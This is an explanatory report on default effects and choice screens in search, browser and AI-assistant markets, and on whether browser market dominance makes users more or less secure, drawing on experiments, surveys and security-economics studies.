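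| Group of Google users | People | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active Choice | 149 | Made them pick a default engine and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then made them pick | 22% |
| Default Change | 136 | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

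(The Switch Bonus figure leaves out people whose Bing pages the researchers had altered, as described below.)

When Google users in the Active Choice group had to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of them, about two people, decided to switch. Among the few participants who started on Bing, 14% moved to Google when asked. Most of them used Microsoft's Edge, where Bing is the default, and some had apparently preferred Google all along.

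Trying Bing made far more difference. When offered $10, 58% of Google users switched to Bing for two weeks. When the researchers then asked them to choose again without payment, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. The Active Choice group had faced the same question without two weeks' experience of Bing. Bing's rating against Google rose by about half a point on a scale from −2 to 2, closing a third of the original gap. In a later survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected (learning) and 57% said they had got used to it (habit), both of which require a period of use.

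Many people were close to indifferent between Bing and Google. A $1 payment gave Bing 31% of the group's searches during the two weeks. At $25, Bing's share was only 74%, so a good number of people strongly preferred Google.

Google users in the Default Change group were offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and were not asked to choose again afterwards. Out of every 100 users, about 81 accepted. Of those 81, about 53 (66%) were still using Bing after a week, 49 (60%) after two weeks and 37 (46%) after two months. Going by the exit survey, about 14 of the 37 would say that they prefer Bing, and about 16 that they forgot to change back or couldn't be bothered. If the researchers had only asked the same 100 people to choose a search engine, about one would have switched. These counts are approximate, because the average Bing share across the whole group, including people who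 turned down the money, settled at 40%.

The researchers also tested whether people respond to quality. For some of those paid to use Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, so that the worst links came first. These users rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Before trying Bing, Google users had expected its results to be almost as bad as the reversed results.

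### What the model adds

Allcott and colleagues could separate three of the causes by comparing the groups. Google users who got step-by-step help didn't switch to Bing much more often than the control group, so the estimated switching cost is tiny, at 0.4 cents per two weeks. The gap between the 40% in the Default Change group and the 22% in the Switch Bonus group shows inattention, because people in both had used Bing, but only the Switch Bonus group had to choose again afterwards. The researchers estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%), and that the others each have an 82% chance of reconsidering it in any given two weeks.

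For people who use Chrome, where Google is the default, the model gives

Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction who never pay attention, q is how good people believe Bing to be relative to Google, and c is the switching cost. S is the fraction of attentive people who would pick Bing at that level of perceived quality and cost. If Bing is the default instead, the formula becomes

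Bing's share = φ + (1 − φ) × S(q* + c)

where q* is Bing's true relative quality, which people now know from using it. In the model, 18% of Chrome users would choose Bing if they knew it well. As the default, Bing would get the 34% who never pay attention and 18% of the other 66%, so about 46% of Chrome users in all. Most of the inattentive ones would rather have Google.

The researchers then simulated several remedies for the American desktop market. They measured the benefit to users in dollars, based on how much money people needed before they would switch.

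| Simulated remedy | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Ideal case: everyone attentive and informed, no switching cost | 75.8% | $5.92 |

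The choice screen has little effect because it addresses inattention and switching costs but doesn't change people's low opinion of Bing. Making Bing the default nearly halves Google's share, but it leaves inattentive people who strongly prefer Google using Bing. A delayed choice screen avoids most of that harm because everyone tries Bing and then chooses. It would be awkward to carry out, since a regulator would have to order Chrome to send every new user to a competitor for two weeks.

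Choice screens can also help the market leader. If every user had to choose, including those on Edge, Google's share would rise slightly, to 89.1%, because many Edge users would leave Bing. They would gain about $42 a year each, and their gains make up nearly all of the benefit in the ideal case. So on desktop computers, Microsoft's default did the most to keep people from the search engine they preferred.

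The $73 loss is a rough estimate. The researchers capped each person's preference for Google at $25 per two weeks, the highest payment they had offered, and a $50 cap would raise the loss to about $110. They also treated inattention as a mistake rather than a sensible way to save effort. But the figure leaves out any long-run gains from competition, such as more investment or cheaper advertising. The data-sharing estimate is more speculative than the rest. It relies on Bing's search logs, which suggest that Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click the top result only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

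The experiment covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger, richer and better educated than the average American adult, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. Some of the groups were small. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a Microsoft-funded research network. The researchers registered their plan for the basic results before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick convenient findings afterwards. The broad pattern is probably right even if the 34% figure is wrong.

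### Choice screens in practice

Regulators have tested choice screens on far more people, though without random assignment. Vasquez Duque compared countries that required a screen with similar countries that didn't, and found that the browser choice screen Microsoft had to show European users from 2010 lowered Internet Explorer's share by about 2 percentage points. Internet Explorer was losing users worldwide at the time, so people could abandon a default they disliked even without a choice screen.

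Google's later choice screen for search engines on Android phones did even less. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that it reduced Google's share in the European Economic Area by less than 1 percentage point. Interventions in Russia and Turkey reduced it by more than 10 percentage points, but they went well beyond adding a choice screen. Russia made Google end its exclusive deals with phone makers and let them preinstall other search engines, and the Russian choice screen offered only Yandex and Mail.ru as alternatives. Turkey did not use a choice screen. It stopped Google from demanding exclusivity, and Huawei, a popular brand there, made Yandex the default on its phones. The large effects came where the default itself changed and a well-known local rival was available.

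The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones since March 2024. Vasquez Duque, using StatCounter data up to early 2025, estimated that the law reduced Chrome's browser share by 1.8 percentage points and Google's search share by about 0.6. Firefox and Opera gained the most, but less than half a point.

Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) found a much better result for Firefox in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*. They used counts from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, of how many copies of the browser ran each day from 2022 to 2025. They compared the 27 EU countries with 43 others, assuming that use would otherwise have followed similar trends. From the fifteenth month after the law took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iOS and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the screens. Averaged over the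 whole period since March 2024, the increases were 60% and 6%.

Apple and Google applied the same rule very differently. Apple showed its browser choice screen to existing users the first time they opened Safari after an update. It later showed the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default, without the "Not Now" button. Apple also began replacing Safari with the chosen browser in the dock at the bottom of the phone. Google mostly showed its choice screen on new or reset phones, and only where Chrome was the default. On most of these phones, Chrome stayed in the dock whatever the user picked.

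Akesson and colleagues roughly estimated how Android users would respond if all of them saw the screen. In a survey across five European countries, 36% of people planned to buy a new phone within a year. If the same share of Android users saw the screen, a 12% rise overall means a rise of about 33% among those who saw it (12 divided by 0.36). Samsung phones account for about half of Android use in the EU, and some of them don't have Chrome as the default. If no Samsung buyer saw the screen, the figure would be about 68%. The difference in how many users saw the screen could therefore explain much of the gap between the platforms, though iPhone and Android users also differ in other ways.

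Firefox also had fewer users on iOS to begin with, averaging about 870,000 active copies a day in the EU, against 3.9 million on Android. Based on those averages, the screens added very roughly 750,000 daily users on iOS and 450,000 on Android. The effect on iOS was therefore less than twice as large in number of users, although it was nine times as large in percentage terms.

Mozilla has a stake in these results. It supplied the data, two of the seven authors work for it, and it had funded an earlier project by four of the others. Yet Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later*, a post in support of the law, credits the analysis to "independent researchers". The estimate could still be right, since the iOS data show a sharp break just after the screens appeared that is hard to explain unless the screens caused it. But the data cover only Firefox, so they can't show which browsers lost users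 or whether other small browsers gained as much.

Mozilla's post also says that people have picked Firefox on a choice screen more than six million times, and that these users are five times as likely to keep it. Six million is several times the rough number of extra daily users, so many of these people must have used Firefox already, must use it only occasionally, or must have gone back to their old browser. The better retention may itself be a default effect, since choosing Firefox on the screen makes it the phone's default browser and inertia then favours keeping it.

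### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In the American experiment, requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share among them from 0.7% to 1.9%. Akesson and colleagues would describe this as an increase of about 170%, and Vasquez Duque as an increase of 1.2 percentage points. Both are correct. Doubling its users may determine whether a small browser company survives, but would barely affect Google. Whether choice screens "work" therefore depends on their goal. There is fairly good evidence that they help keep challengers in business, but poor evidence that they end a firm's dominance.

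Timing explains some of the rest, because Vasquez Duque's data end about a year after the DMA screens appeared, when the effect on Firefox was still growing. Chrome's share is also an imperfect measure of the DMA's effect, because Safari is the default on iPhones and Apple's screen probably moves some people to Chrome.

Tests in which people only imagine choosing tend to overestimate the effect of choice screens. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, tested choice menus on 12,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. According to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020), the results implied that a menu would cut Google's mobile share by 16% to 22%. The real choice screen on European Android phones cut it by less than 1 percentage point. Vasquez Duque's explanation is that participants pay attention to a choice screen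 because they are paid to look at it, while people setting up a new phone just want to get past it.

*Competition by Design*, a paper by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer hosted by Georgetown University, describes an experiment that could partly settle how strongly defaults hold users. It has fifteen conditions on desktop computers and iPhones. Some participants must choose a search engine, some get a list with Google last or missing, and some install a shortcut that switches them to DuckDuckGo automatically. The researchers check later to see which changes lasted. They described data collection as under way, but have apparently not published results.

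### From search engines to agents

No published experiment appears to have given people different default AI assistants and tracked which ones they use. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026), a choice experiment registered in January 2026, varies the provider, abilities and price, but not the default. The closest evidence comes from surveys, which mostly cover chatbots rather than agents that click and buy.

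*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou, who works at the firm Profound, asked which assistants they had used in the past month and which one they used for most tasks. The last column below divides each assistant's figure for most tasks by its figure for past-month use.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main users as a share of all its users |
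|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Perplexity | 10.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

Microsoft and Meta, which bundle their assistants with products people already use, have got many people to try them, but few of those people rely on them. Bundling seems to do more to get people to try an assistant than to make them loyal to it. The table can't prove this, since Perplexity's figure is also low even though most of its users have to seek it out. Gemini did much better than Copilot, perhaps because people like it more, or because Google has more places to put it.

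People also combine assistants far more than they combine search engines. In Zou's survey, 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% of 170 respondents used at least two assistants, though its respondents came largely from technology forums. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, only 6.6% of people did more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default. A model in which each person picks either Google or Bing therefore fits agents rather badly, because Google can gain a user without OpenAI losing one.

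Being the default also helps an agent less, at first, than it helps a search engine. A default search engine gets every query typed into the address bar, even if the user has never thought about which engine to use. The agent in Chrome's side panel gets no tasks until someone opens the panel and enters one. Most people still do tasks like booking a flight themselves, so for now users who don't think about agents won't use one, even if it is bundled with their browser. This would change if browsers began to pass requests from the address bar straight to their own agents.

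After the first few tasks, switching costs probably grow much faster than they do in search, where Allcott and colleagues found almost none. A useful agent holds passwords, connected accounts and a memory of what the user likes. For *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten people in their twenties kept diaries of their use of AI models. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because they didn't want to explain themselves again. One, a wildlife photographer, kept using Gemini for his hobby because its memory already included his love of birds. He thought he could teach Claude the same things in a day, but found the idea too annoying. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the diaries show that someone can use several assistants and still feel tied to one of them for a particular purpose.

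The agent that people try first may therefore have a lasting advantage, but two studies of AI assistants offer only weak evidence of this. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. However, people who have already left one product may be harder to please. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that trust comes from use, but people who trust a product are also more likely to use it. The Bing experiment ruled out such alternative explanations by assigning people at random, and nobody has yet done the same for assistants.

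Users may also be less inattentive when a company changes a familiar product in an obvious way. Google made AI the starting point of its search engine in May 2026. According to EMARKETER's *DuckDuckGo rides anti-AI backlash as Google Search shifts toward genAI*, American installs of DuckDuckGo's app then averaged 18% above the previous week's level between 20 and 25 May. But DuckDuckGo had only 1.74% of the American search market in April, so this was a small group of annoyed users, and install figures don't measure how many of them kept the app.

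Economic theory also suggests that early defaults matter. Hovenkamp (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, models search engines that improve with use. In this model, even small switching costs can matter, because the default engine gets more use, improves faster and pulls further ahead. When a dominant firm has the default for most users, rivals invest less. A default for a smaller firm can have the opposite effect, so Hovenkamp doubts that regulators should abolish defaults altogether. Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, argue that a choice screen is good for users in the short run but can deprive the weaker firm of the users it needs to improve. They also find that giving each firm half of the defaults can leave users worse off, because each firm can then show more ads to its captive users.

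The Bing logs suggest that this feedback is weak in search. It could be stronger for agents, because records of which bookings failed, and at which step, are useful for training and hard to get otherwise, but no public data show whether it is. The theory also assumes that the firm with the default has the better or more popular product. Google has the browser, but ChatGPT is the main assistant for more than twice as many people as Gemini. A choice screen for assistants, like the one the UK plans, might therefore help OpenAI a good deal and do little for lesser-known companies such as Perplexity, which only 47% of the people in Zou's survey had heard of.

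A trial period worked best in the simulations, but it would be a less reliable way to judge agents. In two weeks, a person would learn how fast an agent is and how often it gets stuck on a form, but would rarely find out that it had missed a cheaper flight. They would learn almost nothing about how well it resists hidden instructions on a web page, because an attack may not occur in that time, and a successful one may leave no visible trace.

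## Does market power make browsers safer or less safe?

Few people can tell how secure a browser is, even after using it for years, so few choose one for its security. A vendor whose users are unlikely to leave therefore has little to lose by neglecting security. But a defence costs about as much to build for ten million users as for a billion, so a large vendor can afford work that a small one can't. It can also press websites to become safer. Microsoft neglected Internet Explorer for years after beating Netscape, while Google used Chrome's large share to help get most of the web encrypted. They acted differently mostly because their incentives differed.

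### Why vendors spend too little on security

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart start by offering the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will accept that, so only bad cars stay on sale, and once buyers realise this the price drops to $1,000.

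Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought security products had the same problem. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore extended the argument to software in general and added that even vendors often don't know how secure their products are. A free browser's price can't fall, but its maker still has a reason to improve the things users notice, such as speed, before the things they don't notice.

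Browser vendors also escape most of the losses from attacks. Anderson compared how banks in different countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. American banks had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security and still had much less fraud, because the European banks had grown careless about complaints that cost them nothing. A browser vendor is usually in the same position as the European banks. If a malicious page empties someone's account, the loss falls on that person, their bank or a shop.

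Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, which is one reason Anderson gives for why software markets tend to produce a dominant firm. A defence written in software also costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and this is the main economic argument that size helps security.

Anderson and Moore expected security to be worst while companies are still fighting over a market. Testing delays a release, and strict rules annoy the outside developers whose programs make a platform attractive, so it is rational to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". After winning, the company adds security, often more than users need, because it can also lock them in. In *Economics and Internet Security*, Moore and Anderson (2011) again described vendors neglecting security at first and adding it after they dominate. If AI agents follow this pattern, the danger is greatest during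 the present contest, regardless of which company wins.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A defence costs $20 million a year and prevents one loss of $200 for every 1,000 users. A dominant browser has a billion users, and only 2% of those who suffer a loss would leave, because habit is strong. A challenger has 10 million users, and 30% of those who suffer a loss would leave, because they have already switched browsers once. Each user who leaves costs the vendor $50.

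| Per year | Dominant vendor | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Users' gain | $200 million | $2 million |
| Departures prevented | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Vendor's gain | $1 million | $150,000 |
| Vendor's gain if it must also pay 10% of losses | $21 million | $350,000 |
| Vendor's gain if publicity also drives away unharmed users | $51 million | $7.6 million |

The defence costs $20 million. If the dominant vendor builds it, users save ten times that amount, but the vendor gets back only $1 million, so the vendor doesn't build it. The challenger would gain fifteen times as much per user (1.5 cents against 0.1 cent), but it doesn't build the defence either, and is right not to because it has so few users. Even if every harmed user left, the challenger would lose only $500,000.

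If a law makes vendors pay 10% of their users' losses, the dominant vendor gains $21 million from the defence and builds it. A share below 9.5% would be too small to make it build the defence. The challenger wouldn't build it even if it had to pay its users' losses in full, because it would gain only $2.15 million. Liability works on the dominant vendor because its users suffer most of the losses. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) offers some evidence that real vendors respond to the law, as it found that they fixed flaws faster under legislative pressure.

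Publicity can have the same effect without a law. The last row of the table shows the case where news of the losses drives away 0.1% of the dominant browser's unharmed users and 1.5% of the challenger's. The dominant vendor then has ample reason to act. The challenger would have enough reason only if it expected to lose about 4% of its users, which is possible for a small company named in the headlines.

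Ten challengers of this size could also share the cost, at $2 million each. Their users would save $20 million in total, so the defence would just break even for society. Each company would still gain only $150,000, or $350,000 with the 10% liability, which is far less than its share of the cost. With publicity, each would gain $7.6 million, but only if users could switch to a safer browser. If all ten browsers had the same weakness, users would have little reason to switch between them.

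Real challengers are better off than the ones in the example, because many of them build on Chromium, which gives them Google's defences without paying for most of the work. When people are harmed on the web, Google may also lose more than the cost of a user leaving, since it earns most of its money from advertising and wants people to keep searching and shopping. But a browser with a billion users attracts more attackers, so its losses per 1,000 users may be higher.

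### Internet Explorer after it won

Microsoft released six major versions of Internet Explorer between August 1995 and August 2001. The seventh came out in October 2006, more than five years after the sixth. For much of that time over 90% of people on the web used Internet Explorer.

Internet Explorer 6 became notorious for its security problems. In June 2004 criminals planted code on legitimate websites that infected visitors through flaws in the browser, and the American government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers as one possible precaution. Brian Krebs, then a Washington Post reporter, later found that attack code for known, serious and unpatched flaws in Internet Explorer 6 and earlier versions was publicly available on 284 days in 2006, compared with nine days for Firefox. The difference partly reflects how many people were looking for ways to attack Internet Explorer,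 but Microsoft still left its users exposed for most of the year.

The timing suggests that competition led Microsoft to resume work on its browser. Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004, and three months later Bill Gates announced Internet Explorer 7 for Windows XP. Microsoft had previously planned to release its next browser only with the next version of Windows.

Competition can't explain all of Microsoft's behavior. Computer worms had badly embarrassed the company in 2003, and in August 2004, before Firefox 1.0 was out, it shipped a large security update for Windows XP that also tightened Internet Explorer. It therefore seems that public embarrassment led Microsoft to make the urgent repairs, and the threat of losing users led it to build a better browser. Another factor was that the next version of Windows was years late, which delayed the browser Microsoft had planned to ship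 with it.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) is more favorable to monopoly. In its model, a monopolist releases a product with fewer bugs than a competing firm would, but later than is best for society. With two firms, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier, with more bugs, and then spends more on patches. The model describes the rush to release under competition quite well, and Microsoft did delay products for security at this time. But the model is about when to release a product, and it applies less to a company that has already released one and moved its attention elsewhere.

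### The monoculture debate

A dominant product could be dangerous even if its maker took every reasonable care. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared Windows to a single crop planted across a whole country. According to market research it cited, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. An attacker who found one flaw could therefore use it on nearly every machine, and a worm could spread from one computer to the next without having to work on different systems. Backup computers would not help if they had the same flaw.

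The seven experts also blamed Microsoft's business strategy for the number of flaws. They argued that Microsoft had tied its programs tightly to Windows to make them hard to replace, and that this made the whole system too complex to check. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones and therefore 15 to 35 times as many flaws, based on the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code.

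The general point about complexity is sound, but these numbers deserve little weight. Nobody had counted the flaws, and the calculation for Internet Explorer appears to contain an error. The report says the browser's code grew by 220% a year and its complexity by 380%. If complexity rises with the square of code size, 220% growth in code would increase complexity by more than 900%. The 380% figure is right only if the code grew *to* 220% of its previous size.

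To increase diversity, they recommended that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and that Microsoft publish the interfaces that rivals needed. They saw little point in breaking up the company, since that would produce two monopolies. They also warned that Microsoft might use new security technology to lock users in further, for example with an email program that would connect only to Microsoft's own servers.

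The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that published the report, had pressed for action against Microsoft in the United States and Europe, but it said the experts reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer, the first-named author, lost his job at the security consultancy @Stake after the report appeared, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

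In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, a follow-up written about two years later, Geer made no claim to originality and traced the word "monoculture" to a 1997 talk by the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest.

Critics replied that attackers go where the users are, so criminals would attack other systems too if they became popular. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes the analyst Michael Gartenberg as saying that Macintosh users regularly had virus problems in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits. This is a good reply to the claim that Windows was uniquely bad, but it doesn't address the argument about a single flaw reaching everyone.

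If ten equally good systems shared the market, each flaw would expose a tenth of the machines, but attackers would have ten sets of flaws to choose from, so the average damage might not change. Diversity would mainly reduce the chance that everything fails on the same day, which matters much more to a hospital system or a power grid than to someone worried about their own bank account.

Some diversity is also possible inside one product. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so an attack that worked on one machine would often fail on the next. CIO Insight reports that Geer felt "total vindication". The change supported Geer and his colleagues' diagnosis but weakened the case for their remedy, because Microsoft could add this diversity without losing market share.

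Quick updates are another partial substitute. The Slammer worm of 2003 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, but many people had not installed the patch. Microsoft was then issuing a patch about every six days. Chrome has updated itself automatically since its launch in 2008, which gives attackers less time to exploit a known flaw. A rule based on brand names would do little for browsers today. An office that split its staff between Chrome and Edge would satisfy the 50% limit, yet a flaw in Chromium, which both browsers use, could affect everyone.

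### Do rivals make vendors patch faster?

The time a vendor takes to fix a flaw is one of the few parts of security that outsiders can measure. Several vendors sometimes have the same flaw, for instance because they use the same code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. They separated affected companies that competed in the same market from those that only shared the flaw. Having more of either kind made a vendor patch faster.

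Customers can compare how quickly direct competitors respond to the same problem, and may punish the slowest. Companies in other markets matter because once one vendor releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it in products that are still unpatched.

*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the research, estimated that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average and the threat of disclosure by about 24. Sales that were 10% higher were associated with a patch about 2.5 days earlier. If that relationship held over a wide range, a vendor would need roughly seven times the sales to gain as much speed as it did from competition. The findings therefore support both sides, but they favor competition.

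Browser vendors, by contrast, patched flaws about five days faster for each fewer competitor in the market, according to *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017). Jo studied 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016, about three-quarters of them in Internet Explorer. The average patch took 100 days. The five-day estimate allows for the severity and type of flaw, the vendor, the age of the software and the date.

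Jo explains this with a model in which browsers are free and vendors compete only on security. Some users are loyal and never switch. The rest divide among the vendors in proportion to how secure each browser is. In equilibrium, each vendor chooses the security level

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where n is the number of vendors, B the fraction of loyal users, a the revenue from each user and φ the cost of security. With one vendor, s is zero, because the company pays for security and gains no users from it. The level is highest with two. If we call that level 100, it falls to 94 with three vendors, 80 with five and 60 with ten, because each has fewer users to win. Total spending nevertheless rises by 80% between two vendors and ten, so much of the extra money pays for the same work done several times. Loyalty lowers security whatever the number of vendors. If half of all users never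 switch, each vendor's level drops by 29%.

The model is a strong argument against having either one browser or very many. But it assumes that users can see which browser is more secure, and by Akerlof's argument they can't. If they can't, even two vendors may compete on something other than security.

Jo's evidence on dominance is weaker than the evidence on the number of vendors. In one type of statistical model, designed for counts, having fewer rivals speeds up patching in general but slows it for a dominant vendor. The coefficients imply that losing one rival lengthens patching time by about 21% for a vendor with at least 40% of the market, and by about 59% for one with at least half. Ordinary regression gives no significant effect, and only about 50 of the 586 flaws belonged to a vendor with at least half of the market. The count model's coefficients also imply that such a vendor patched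 faster than others when there were six or more browsers, so they don't show that dominance always slows patching. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reached the same broad conclusion with data from 2009 to 2018.

The two studies measured different kinds of competition. Arora and colleagues looked at many kinds of software and at vendors facing the same flaw, where a slow response is easy to spot. Jo counted the browsers with more than 0.5% of the market, but one more tiny browser probably puts little pressure on Microsoft or Google. The study by Arora and colleagues is therefore better evidence about rivalry, although it covers 2000 to 2003 and includes no dominant vendor like today's Google.

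Publicity may matter more than the number of rivals. In Jo's data, vendors patched nearly 50 days faster when the flaw became public on schedule. Publicity probably didn't cause all of that gap, because the programmes that reported the flaws often published them once a patch was out, so a fast patch could lead to early publication. Mozilla also patched about 25 days faster than Microsoft, despite having far less money.

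### What Chrome did with its share

Some defences work only if thousands of other organisations adopt them. Anderson and Moore describe this problem with more secure versions of the internet's basic protocols, which bring little benefit until many others use them, so everyone waits for someone else to go first. A browser with a large market share can end the wait by putting websites that don't adopt a defence at a disadvantage.

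HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Without it, someone on the same café network can read or alter a page in transit. Websites have to do the work of switching, but most of the benefit goes to their visitors. In January 2017 Chrome began marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Chrome had about 53% of the browser market in 2017, so few businesses could ignore the warning. By Google's count, the share of pages that Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% around 2020.

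Others also helped encryption spread. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that Mozilla helped to found, began giving websites free certificates in late 2015, and Firefox introduced its own warning on password pages in the same month as Chrome. Encryption would almost certainly have spread more slowly without Chrome's labels, though nobody can say how far it would have spread.

Certificate Transparency depended more on Google. A certificate is a digital document that confirms a website's identity, and browsers trust the companies that issue them. In 2011 an intruder at one issuer, DigiNotar, created false certificates that someone then used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Google's engineers proposed that issuers record every certificate in public logs, where a website's owner could spot a false one. Issuers had little reason to do this voluntarily, but Chrome required it for certain certificates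 from 2015, and for all new ones from the end of April 2018. Apple followed that October. Firefox did not enforce the rule until 2025, but its users benefited earlier because issuers already had to log certificates for Chrome.

A browser doesn't have to be dominant to have this kind of influence. It only has to be too large for websites to ignore, and several browsers can be that large at once. In 2019 the industry body for browsers and certificate issuers voted down a proposal to shorten the life of certificates to about a year. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer, and the issuers complied. Safari had less than a fifth of web use, but no bank or shop could accept losing every customer with an iPhone.

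Site isolation is a better example of what a browser maker can do with money, since it needed no cooperation from websites. It runs each site in a separate process, so a malicious page that exploits a bug still has trouble reaching data from the user's bank or email. Google turned it on for nearly all desktop users of Chrome in mid-2018, after years of work, and accepted that the browser would use 10–13% more memory. Firefox completed its own version in late 2021.

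An example from Anderson shows why this kind of defence is so valuable. A program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, apparently by mistake.) Testing for 10,000 times as long as the attacker barely helps, while one change that makes many different bugs less harmful can help a lot. Such changes tend to be large engineering projects, which favours rich vendors, but smaller companies that build on Chromium got site isolation without repeating the work.

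### Third-party cookies

Google was much slower to act on third-party cookies, where protecting users threatened advertising. These cookies come from a company other than the site a person is visiting, usually an advertising firm whose code appears on many sites. The firm can use them to follow the person from site to site. This tracking is more a privacy problem than a security one, but users have the same trouble seeing the harm.

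Safari began to restrict this tracking in 2017 and blocked all third-party cookies by default in March 2020. Firefox started blocking cookies from known trackers for all its users in September 2019. In January 2020, Google promised that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years, once it had developed other ways to target and measure advertising.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021 into Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. It feared that the change would hurt Google's advertising rivals more than Google, which could still learn a lot from people's use of Search and YouTube. In February 2022 Google made legally binding commitments to develop replacements for the cookies under the CMA's supervision, not to favour its own advertising business, and to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies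 so that the CMA could intervene.

Google postponed its removal of third-party cookies three times. In January 2024 it blocked them for 1% of Chrome users as a test, but in July it gave up the plan and proposed to let users choose instead. In April 2025 it also dropped the new choice prompt. The CMA released Google from its commitments that October, and Google retired most of the replacement technologies.

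Protecting revenue is too simple an explanation for why Google kept the cookies. The CMA was concerned that removing them would strengthen Google, and many advertisers and publishers fought the plan. But a company with no advertising business would not have needed to invent replacements first. Apple earned little from tracking people across websites and blocked it without much delay. Mozilla depended on payments from search engines for most of its income, yet it blocked tracking too, perhaps because privacy was one of the few things it could offer that Chrome didn't.

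Chrome's size also made the change harder to carry out. Safari could block the cookies without supervision from a competition authority, because advertisers could still reach most people through other browsers. The same decision by Chrome could have reshaped the advertising industry in Google's favour. The CMA had good reason to step in, but Chrome's users went without a protection that users of smaller browsers had enjoyed for years.

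### When each effect wins

A browser vendor's size helps safety most when a defence is expensive to build or needs websites to cooperate, and does not threaten the vendor's main source of income. HTTPS met these conditions. Websites had to do some work to adopt encryption, but it did not harm Google's advertising, and it protected the searches and purchases on which Google's income depends. Blocking third-party cookies threatened Google's advertising income, and the company's large market share made this conflict of interest more serious.

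Dominance does the most damage when users have no alternative and don't know they have been harmed. Microsoft faced no serious browser rival for several years, so it lost few users even after bad publicity. A credible rival puts pressure on the dominant company even before it wins many users. Firefox had only a few percent of the market when Microsoft announced Internet Explorer 7.

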